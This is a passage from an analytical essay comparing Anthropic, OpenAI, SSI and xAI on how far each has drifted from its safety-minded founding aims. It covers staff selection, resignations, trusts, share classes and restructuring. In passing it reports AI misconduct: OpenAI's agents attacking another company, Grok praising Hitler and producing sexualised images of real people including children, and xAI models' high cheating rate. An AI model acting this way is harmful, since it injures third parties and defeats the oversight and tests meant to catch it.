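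Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research may be a better test, because no law requires it. If OpenAI or Google adopted a similar wait voluntarily, without a new incident of its own, copying would be the most natural explanation. It would also show that a burdensome precaution can spread by copying, which is much less certain than for an easy one. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of how well AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments. The companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content, and worst on protecting their model weights.

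## Staff, trustees and shareholders

Amodei says that candidates who join Anthropic because of its safety practices put pressure on the companies they turn down. These hires may affect Anthropic even more. A lab's staff write the tests, notice when a model behaves oddly and can refuse to work on a project, so a lab full of people who worry about AI could stay careful after its written promises have weakened. Anthropic also has formal checks on its leaders. It is a public benefit corporation, and a trust elects most of its directors.

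### Hiring people who already agree

*The People Make the Place* (1987), by the psychologist Benjamin Schneider, is a well-known account of how an organisation's staff become alike. People apply to organisations whose goals appeal to them (attraction), the organisation hires the applicants who seem to fit (selection), and those who turn out not to fit tend to leave (attrition). After some years the staff have a lot in common, and because the founders' goals started the process, the organisation continues to resemble its founders without anyone enforcing it.

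In 1998 Schneider and three colleagues tested part of this theory with personality data on about 13,000 managers from 142 American organisations. Managers in the same organisation tended to have similar personalities. But the study did not measure beliefs, and it could not show whether the managers were already similar when they joined or became so afterwards.

Anthropic fits the theory fairly well. Many recruits come for the mission, the company interviews candidates about values as well as skills, and all seven founders are still there. By the end of 2024, only three of OpenAI's eleven founders remained. But Schneider thought the process could go too far, because people who think alike are slow to notice that their surroundings have changed. If everyone at a lab believes the world is safer when their lab wins, they may test its models carefully but rarely ask whether it should be racing.

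Growth dilutes the safety-minded workforce that a lab first attracts. Suppose a lab has 500 employees, 400 of whom joined mainly because they feared careless AI development. It grows to 5,000, and half of the new recruits share that motive while the rest come for the pay or the interesting work. The safety-motivated share falls from 80% to 53%, although nobody has changed their mind. If the lab then breaks a promise and a fifth of the safety-motivated staff leave, replacing them with the same mix of recruits lowers the share to 48%.

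Growth causes most of the decline in this example. But people who resign over one broken promise are probably the ones who would have objected to the next, so losing them matters more than the drop of five percentage points alone. In Schneider's model, people who don't fit a company leave, so once the company has drifted, attrition starts to remove the people who fitted it best at the start.

Anthropic had about 500 employees in mid-2024 and has recruited thousands since. There seems to be no public data on how their beliefs vary with when they joined, though an anonymous survey could collect some cheaply. Some late recruits are as worried as the founders. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined in late 2025 to work on Claude's character, and wrote at the time that he saw a double-digit chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future.

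### Moves between the labs

The most useful public figures on staff movements come from an analysis of career histories that the venture capital firm SignalFire published in May 2025. Anthropic had kept 80% of its recruits for at least two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. For every engineer who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, eight moved the other way. Between Anthropic and DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

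These ratios exaggerate Anthropic's appeal, because a larger company has more people to lose and a fast-growing one has more jobs to offer. If OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic, and engineers at both were equally likely to switch, the ratio would be 3 to 1. With that difference in size, the reported ratio would mean that an engineer at OpenAI was less than three times as likely to switch as one at Anthropic. The retention figures also seem only weakly related to the founders' motives. Google kept almost as large a share of its staff as Anthropic did, while OpenAI, another safety-motivated lab, lost a third of its staff. All the figures predate most of Anthropic's hiring.

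In the summer of 2025, Meta offered enormous pay packages to researchers at several leading labs, a rough test of whether they would leave for money. In a memo to staff that June, Mark Zuckerberg named eleven recruits. Seven came from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, an engineer who had previously spent 11 years at Meta. Amodei said that many of his employees had turned Meta down. They may have stayed because they believed in the mission, but Anthropic's value was also rising so fast that leaving could have cost them a lot of money. Now that the company is listed, its employees will be able to sell their shares and leave rich, and the earliest recruits, who are probably the most committed, have the most to sell.

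Staff are also far from fully sorted into labs that share their views. In February 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting the two limits on military use that Anthropic was defending against the Pentagon.

### Two resignations and an appeal

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself, and wrote in a post that "Neither company is acting responsibly". The post had 104 million views by the next day, according to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026).

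Coxon moved from OpenAI to the lab with the more cautious reputation, then left that lab too, because he thought it was taking too much risk. One resignation can't establish a trend of cautious staff leaving the more cautious lab. He is one of the few people who have done the same kind of research at both labs, so he is a useful witness on whether they have become alike. But his statement doesn't show that they have, because two quite different companies could both be acting irresponsibly.

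Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), he put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk. Hubinger had defended Anthropic's pause commitment in 2023, and he stayed after the company dropped it. Anthropic deserves credit for letting a senior employee say this in public and keep his job. It is harder to tell whether such statements change what the company does. Amodei published his call for a slower pace four days after Coxon resigned, but he may already have written most of it when Coxon left.

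David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), in Digital Market Reports, says he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. It had just ended an eleven-day pause, so the reply had some substance. Robinson's complaint was about how one company worked, which he had seen closely in his job, while Coxon's was mainly about the race. The two resignations suggest that both labs are losing worried staff.

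Public resignations are a biased sample, because most people leave quietly. Until 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic also had some departing employees sign agreements not to criticise them. Both companies stopped after OpenAI's agreements became a scandal.

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which urged more people to quit. If enough people left, the labs would slow down, because good researchers are hard to replace, and would find it harder to reassure the public by pointing to the serious people who work there. But if only a few safety-minded employees leave, each lab loses the people most likely to object to a dangerous release and carries on with the rest.

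Those who stay usually answer that they can study the most capable models, argue against bad decisions from the inside and speak out if arguing fails. This is a good answer only if employees can change what a company does, and sometimes they can. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise less than seven years later.

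Employees are also likely to lose bargaining power. A threat to leave works because a lab needs its researchers, and Claude is already taking over part of their work. If a model could replace all of them, the company could let dissenters go and hardly slow down. Staff who save their influence for a more dangerous moment may have little left by then.

### What public benefit status allows people to enforce

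According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must weigh the interests of shareholders, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the company's public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, lets only shareholders sue to enforce this balance. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's May valuation, 2% would have been worth about $19 billion. At the offer price in November, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares. The listing therefore made such a lawsuit far easier to bring, and a small charity could now do it.

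Winning a lawsuit would be much harder. A court will generally accept a decision if the directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and made a choice that a sensible person could approve. A board that released a risky model after reading a long safety report would probably pass. Shareholders can also sue on the opposite ground, that the board gave their financial interests too little weight. Public benefit status mostly protects directors who choose caution and does little to make them choose it.

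Anthropic accepts much of this. Its paper *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that the company's legal form allows directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it. The company created the Trust to fill that gap.

### How the Trust chooses directors

The Trust has five trustee seats. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and appoint new trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. The trustees use a special Class T share to elect four of the company's seven directors. All seven directors supervise the chief executive.

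The founders planned to give the Trust this power gradually. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a five-member board on which the Trust would elect one director at first, then two, and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The Trust gained the right to elect four of seven directors in February 2026, the same month Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

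Despite that right, the Trust has not always had a majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists the board as it stood in early October. The Trust had elected Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other three directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative. The charter let the chief executive break ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided any vote that split the Trust's directors from the other three. Narasimhan had joined only in April, so the Trust's four directors served together for a few weeks at most.

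Zinner notes that under the new charter, written for the listing, one of the Trust's four seats requires additional approval. The Trust can therefore fill only three of the seven seats without someone else's agreement, one short of a majority.

The trustees have also changed. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four in October. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs a global health charity. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. None of them made their name in AI safety. Only one of the original five did, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who left the Trust in 2024 and joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI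 safety body. Such a body may be adequate for noticing a dishonest chief executive but less so for judging a disputed argument about whether a model is safe.

### Votes after the listing

Anthropic now has five classes of share, which separate a claim on profits from a say in how the company is run.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
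| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Trust | Elects four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can choose them on their own. Public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, according to the filing Lichtenberg quotes. The founders own roughly a tenth of the company, and Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026) put Amodei's stake at about 2%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but would still keep their voting majority. If a majority of the founders can't agree, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions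 as the Class A votes. Class F disappears if the founders' joint company has fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The 5% of the company that Anthropic gave its public benefit fund is Class N stock, which carries no vote.

Shareholder pressure is a common cause of drift, but under this structure shareholders who want faster growth can't replace or outvote the founders. If Anthropic becomes less careful, its leaders can't blame a shareholder revolt, though they could still blame the need for money. As Zinner points out, business partners have contractual rights that their shares don't give them. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A lab that slowed down and missed such targets might lose money it had counted on.

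### Who can overrule the Trust

When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The lawyers who described the design called this a failsafe. They had a reasonable case, since nobody could otherwise correct serious mistakes made by five trustees who choose their own successors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that outsiders could not assess the failsafe without knowing how large the supermajority had to be, and that Amazon and Google might hold enough shares to reach it.

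The listing has largely removed the worry that Amazon and Google would overrule the Trust. Zinner reports that they owned 14.6% and 13.4% of the company after the share sale, but as Class N stock. The founders are now the people most likely to overrule the Trust, and Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing them to do so if the employees join them.

If he is right, the Trust's strength depends partly on who works at Anthropic. A staff that still shares the founders' original fears might refuse to help weaken it. But employees whose savings are in Anthropic shares might side with the founders against trustees who had stopped a profitable release. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them had been about to sell shares at a high price. Altman was back within days, and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic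 Goes Public*, notes that most of the directors who had removed him left. (An independent review later found that the board had acted over a breakdown in trust and not over AI safety.)

### Could the Trust stop a release?

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a release against Amodei's wishes, they would first have to learn that it was dangerous. Anthropic must warn them before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but they depend on the company for most of what they know. They would then have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them. The board could then order management to wait, and might have to replace the chief executive if he refused. This could easily take longer than the few weeks in which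 a release decision is still open.

Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. By contrast, OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general explicitly gives a safety committee the power to halt such a release. Frazier also called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and said the founders had helped select the first trustees. loops adds that the agreement governing the Trust and a voting agreement that might limit how the Trust appoints directors were both still unpublished in early October.

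Anthropic answers that the trustees are independent, have no money at stake and choose most of the board, which gives them more power than any public shareholder has. The company called the Trust an experiment when it announced it. In the exchange with Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei replies more broadly to critics that a company of Anthropic's size ought to face harsh criticism almost every day, and that its record of costly decisions stands up to it. But the leaders made those decisions when they wanted to be careful. The Trust exists for the occasions when they don't, and no such occasion has become public.

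There is no public account of the Trust blocking or reversing a decision about a model, a contract or a safety policy. Anthropic has to consult the Trust before changing its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the trustees presumably knew about the February 2026 rewrite, which went ahead. They may have obtained changes in private, or managers may have dropped plans they expected the trustees to oppose, but outsiders wouldn't see either. So far the Trust has visibly used its power only to appoint directors, and it left one of the directors' seats empty for at least four months in a year when Anthropic was rewriting its charter and preparing to sell shares.

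## OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence and xAI compared

Anthropic has kept some expensive commitments, loosened others and come to need money on the same scale as its rivals. One company's record can't show whether this is typical of labs founded over fears about AI. OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and xAI are the obvious labs to compare it with, because their founders gave similar reasons for starting them.

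### What OpenAI promised at the start

OpenAI is the oldest of the four labs and has had the most time to move away from its founding aims. Altman, Musk, Sutskever, Brockman and others announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Earlier that year, Altman had written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Backers pledged $1 billion, but donations eventually totaled only about $130 million.

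Except for the part about money, those aims are too vague to break. OpenAI made a more specific promise in its 2018 charter. It worried that the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, could become a race. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

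This clause obliges OpenAI to give way when a rival is careful, whereas later competitor clauses let a lab do less on safety when its rivals are careless. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader can take every precaution if the lab behind it doesn't mind losing. So if OpenAI were second to a careful lab that believed its promise, that lab wouldn't need to cut corners to stay ahead. But OpenAI also wrote in the charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, so it planned to race until very late and then stop.

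OpenAI has never had to keep the promise, and it could easily argue that the conditions don't yet apply. Its best models and Anthropic's are roughly level, so neither company is clearly about to build AGI first. OpenAI would also decide whether Anthropic counted as value-aligned. Relations between the two are poor, and it is hard to imagine either handing its researchers to the other. During the Pentagon dispute, Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's messaging was "mendacious" and "safety theater", according to Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*. Altman had recently accused Anthropic of "doublespeak".

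OpenAI published new operating principles in April 2026 that do not mention stepping aside (Euronews, 2026). OpenAI acknowledged that it was now "a much larger force in the world" and promised to be open about future changes to the principles. The charter was still on its website in June, so the company has not formally withdrawn its promise to step aside. Anthropic handled its own retreat better in one respect, because it published the new rule and its reasons, which gave critics specific claims to dispute.

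### From capped profits to a public benefit corporation

OpenAI first made a large departure from its founding plan in 2019, when it set up a profit-making arm because it needed billions of dollars for computing power and could not raise that much in donations. It capped investors' returns and left the nonprofit's board in control (Fortune, 2024). The first investors could make up to 100 times their money, and any returns beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

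OpenAI did not release a commercial product until 2020, so customer pressure can't explain the change. It needed capital before it had a product to sell.

The nonprofit board used its control in one serious dispute, when it fired Altman in 2023, and it lost. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure that would end the nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there. That October it turned the business into a public benefit corporation and removed the caps on profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, with employees and other investors holding the rest.

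OpenAI's nonprofit foundation owns just over a quarter of the company but can still appoint and remove all of the company's directors. Fortune (2026) wrote that the nonprofit had ceded almost three-quarters of its control, but that fraction describes ownership. Under the terms agreed with the attorneys general, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when dealing with safety and security, and the foundation's safety committee can halt a release.

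On paper, these powers are stronger than those of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can't choose a majority of the board alone. But nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure took effect, so most of them were overseeing themselves. The chair of the safety committee, Zico Kolter, was an exception.

OpenAI plainly drifted from its founding aims when it removed the profit caps. The nonprofit kept control, at least formally, partly because OpenAI had begun as a charity, which gave two state officials a say in its future. Anthropic was never a charity, and only its shareholders can sue to enforce its public purpose. The legal form that OpenAI's founders chose in 2015 may have protected their aims more than their successors' beliefs did.

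### The word "safely"

OpenAI also shortened its mission statement in its tax filing for 2024. The old version referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025), which Altman signed three weeks after the restructuring, the mission is only to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the company's filings over the years and found that OpenAI deleted almost the entire statement in a single filing, after leaving it unchanged the year before.

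Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability, was the first to notice the change. In an article carried by Claims Journal (2026), he linked it to OpenAI's growing focus on profit and noted that the company faced several lawsuits over the safety of its products.

The removal of "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI opened its 2018 charter with nearly the same short sentence about benefiting all of humanity, then made extensive promises about safety. The company seems to have replaced one of its old mission statements with another. The removal of the phrase about financial return is more informative, because that phrase had stopped being true. A mission statement in a tax form doesn't stop anyone from releasing a model, so rewording it matters much less than ending the profit caps.

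### Whether drift can reverse

OpenAI's reputation for safety was probably at its lowest in 2024. Jan Leike, who had helped lead its research on controlling very powerful AI, left for Anthropic that year and wrote that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman recalls.

OpenAI behaved quite differently in the second half of 2026. It paused training twice, held back a finished model, made safety cases part of its procedures and agreed to let evaluators work inside the company. At the end of November, Altman and Brockman called for AI labs to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligent systems may become, with safeguards required before each increase, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

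That improvement shows that drift in a lab's practice can be reversed, but not that the founding motive has returned. Most of these measures came after OpenAI's own agents had attacked another company, and while the White House and state legislatures were asking for more. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even purely selfish firms slow down when they are frightened enough. Sutskever made a similar prediction in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He thought AI companies did not yet see their systems as powerful because the systems still made mistakes, and that once this changed, all of them would become "much more paranoid" about safety.

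OpenAI has also not restored what it gave up earlier. The profit caps are gone, the charter's promise is missing from the new principles, and there is no sign of the 20% of computing power it once promised to research on controlling superhuman AI. Some of this would be hard to undo even if OpenAI's leaders wanted to. Changes in ownership are harder to reverse than changes in policy, because a company can bring back a testing rule in a week but can't easily put a cap back on investors who paid for uncapped shares. Anthropic should be in a similar position now that it has sold shares to the public, although its founders hold a majority of the votes and so can't be outvoted.

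### A lab with nothing to sell

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded SSI a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, so as to avoid the pressures that had changed OpenAI. In their announcement they promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles", Fortune reported. Sutskever said that by "safe" he meant "like nuclear safety", not online content moderation, according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*.

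SSI has found investors willing to pay for this. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) counts about $8 billion in three rounds:

- $1 billion in September 2024, at a valuation of $5 billion
- $2 billion in April 2025, at $32 billion
- $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia in July 2026, with no published valuation

Other totals are slightly lower. SSI has roughly 50 employees. Meta reportedly tried to buy it in 2025, and when SSI refused, Gross left to join Meta's own superintelligence lab. Sutskever then became chief executive.

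In more than two years, SSI has released no model, product or research paper. Gavin Baker, an investor in SSI, said in August 2026 that its first model was about to appear. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) repeated this and added that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. No launch followed, which is a reason to treat the article's other claims with caution. FutureSearch now gives SSI an 8% chance of publishing anything in 2026, and a 42% chance of still having shown nothing by the end of 2028.

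SSI's plan has become less firm. When Patel asked whether the company still meant to go straight to superintelligence, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He still liked staying out of the "rat race", which forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But superintelligence might take a long time to build, and he had come to think people need to see powerful AI at work to take it seriously. He said SSI would release its system gradually even under the original plan. Patel offered another argument for releasing early, that aeroplanes and software became safer mostly because people used them, noticed the failures and fixed them.

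Sutskever was describing only a possible change. Eight months later, when SSI and NVIDIA (2026) announced their partnership, SSI still called itself a "straight-shot" lab.

SSI has therefore kept its main promise so far, which means going without revenue. Outsiders can't tell how much, because they don't know whether SSI has a model that customers would want. The founders' reported refusal of Meta's offer is somewhat better evidence of their commitment, because selling a company valued at $32 billion would have made them very rich.

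SSI has attracted investors without selling a product. Sutskever told Patel that $3 billion went further at SSI than it would elsewhere, because other labs use so much of their computing power and staff time to serve customers. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments. By the following summer SSI had accepted a much larger investment, along with enough hardware to increase its computing power tenfold. Nvidia says it invested after getting rare access to SSI's research, so at least one supplier has been able to judge work that the public can't see.

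For now, secrecy may help with investors. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* jokes that once a company has a product, investors will judge it on the product and its revenue, and that a company without one is safe. That works only while investors believe in Sutskever. If they stop, SSI will have no sales to fall back on and could suddenly face pressure to launch something.

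SSI still refuses to sell anything, but that is the only distinct practice outsiders can observe, and there is almost no evidence about whether the lab is careful. It has no known public safety framework, and outsiders have no model to test. California's and New York's AI laws have revenue thresholds, so a lab that sells nothing could build a frontier model without having to publish a plan for its dangers. Rivals can't copy precautions they never see, so SSI contributes little to a race to the top. It may also make mutual restraint harder, since other labs can't tell how far along it is.

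### xAI and the limits of a stated motive

Musk cited the dangers of AI as a reason for helping to found OpenAI and for starting xAI in 2023. But his idea of safety was unusual. He argued that an AI built to seek the truth and be curious about the universe would want to keep humanity around, and that training a model to be politically correct would teach it to lie. On that view, some of the safeguards at other labs are part of the danger. Two founders can fear AI equally and want opposite precautions, so weak safety practices at xAI don't prove that Musk's fear was insincere.

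Musk supported SB 1047, the AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, more firmly than Anthropic, whose letter about the bill was cautious.

xAI's own rules came late. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025, in time for the Paris summit, but the draft applied only to future models. xAI said a revised version would follow within three months, and it took six. One of the tests in the final version concerns loss of control. To pass, a model has to lie less than half the time on a standard test of honesty, so a model that lied in 49 cases out of 100 would be acceptable.

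Even the better frameworks are weak on loss of control. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a slightly different version of the SaferAI study of twelve companies, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that measures against it were "vastly underdeveloped" across the industry. They also checked for a senior executive role responsible for risk. Only Anthropic described one in detail. Three companies mentioned something similar, but OpenAI and xAI did not.

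xAI's conduct around releases has been worse than its paperwork. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in public posts after the company changed its instructions. xAI apologised, but it had released the next version, Grok 4, a day after the posts, without a report on its safety testing. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission publicly, and xAI published a report six weeks later. Around the start of 2026, users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. xAI first restricted the feature to paying customers and blocked it more widely only after regulators in several countries had stepped in.

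The company has also resisted some disclosure. It signed only the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code. In December 2025, the company sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Its models' high cheating rate and its failing grade from the Future of Life Institute are consistent with this record.

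Little of this is drift, because xAI never had careful practices to abandon. Its clearest change was legal. It began as a public benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024. SpaceX, which Musk also controls, bought it in February 2026. Anthropic's founders shared a worry about safety and had worked on it together, whereas at xAI the stated worry seems to have been mainly Musk's. If who chooses to work at a lab does more to keep it careful than what its founder says, that difference could explain much of the contrast between the two.

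### The four labs side by side

| Lab | Need for capital | Dependence on product revenue | Formal control | Present practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Very high, with about $895 billion in computing commitments | Very high | Founders hold a voting majority, and a trust can elect most directors with one approval from outside it | Public risk reports, embedded evaluators and voluntary delays, but no promise to pause alone |
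| OpenAI | Very high, with $122 billion raised in one round | Very high | A nonprofit foundation appoints the board, and its safety committee can halt a release | Pauses after incidents, safety cases and a pilot of embedded evaluators |
| SSI | Much lower but rising, with about $8 billion raised in total | None | Not public | Sells nothing and publishes nothing |
| xAI | Very high | Lower, because SpaceX can cover its losses | Musk, through SpaceX | A lenient framework and late disclosures |

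Need for capital is the factor most closely associated with a lab's drift from its promises. The two labs that have moved furthest from specific promises, OpenAI and Anthropic, have both raised enormous sums, while SSI has raised far less and has kept its main promise. Dependence on product revenue fits this comparison equally well, but need for capital fits the timing better, because OpenAI let in investors before it had anything to sell and SSI's plan began to soften while it still had no customers. The two pressures soon become hard to separate, because a lab that has raised billions needs sales to raise more.

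Formal control fits the evidence worst. OpenAI had a nonprofit board with full legal control, and Anthropic was a public benefit corporation with a trust, but both companies drifted. Formal control can still have an effect, as the attorneys general showed, but it seems to work mainly when someone outside the company can enforce it.

None of these factors explains xAI very well. Musk can fund it from his other businesses and answers to hardly anyone inside it. He has therefore had more freedom than the other founders to put safety ahead of sales, but when a lab is free from commercial pressure, its leader decides how careful it is.

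Four labs are too few to establish much about why some drift more than others. SSI differs from the other three in how much it has drifted, but it also has the smallest staff, was founded last and is the only one that has never released a model. A trait that singles out one of the four labs by chance has a one-in-four chance of singling out SSI, so about three in a dozen such traits would look like good explanations. Age is a particular problem, since SSI may not have had time to drift.

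The labs aren't independent of each other either. Musk and Sutskever helped found OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders worked there, so all four labs come from one small group of people who knew and often distrusted one another. A broader sample might include DeepMind, whose founders were also worried about AI before Google bought it in 2014, but including it would blur the contrast between safety-motivated labs and Google.

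If SSI ever starts selling a product, it could supply better evidence than any of this, because researchers could compare the same lab before and after it entered the market. But they would need a record of how it works now, and so far SSI has shown its research only to investors.
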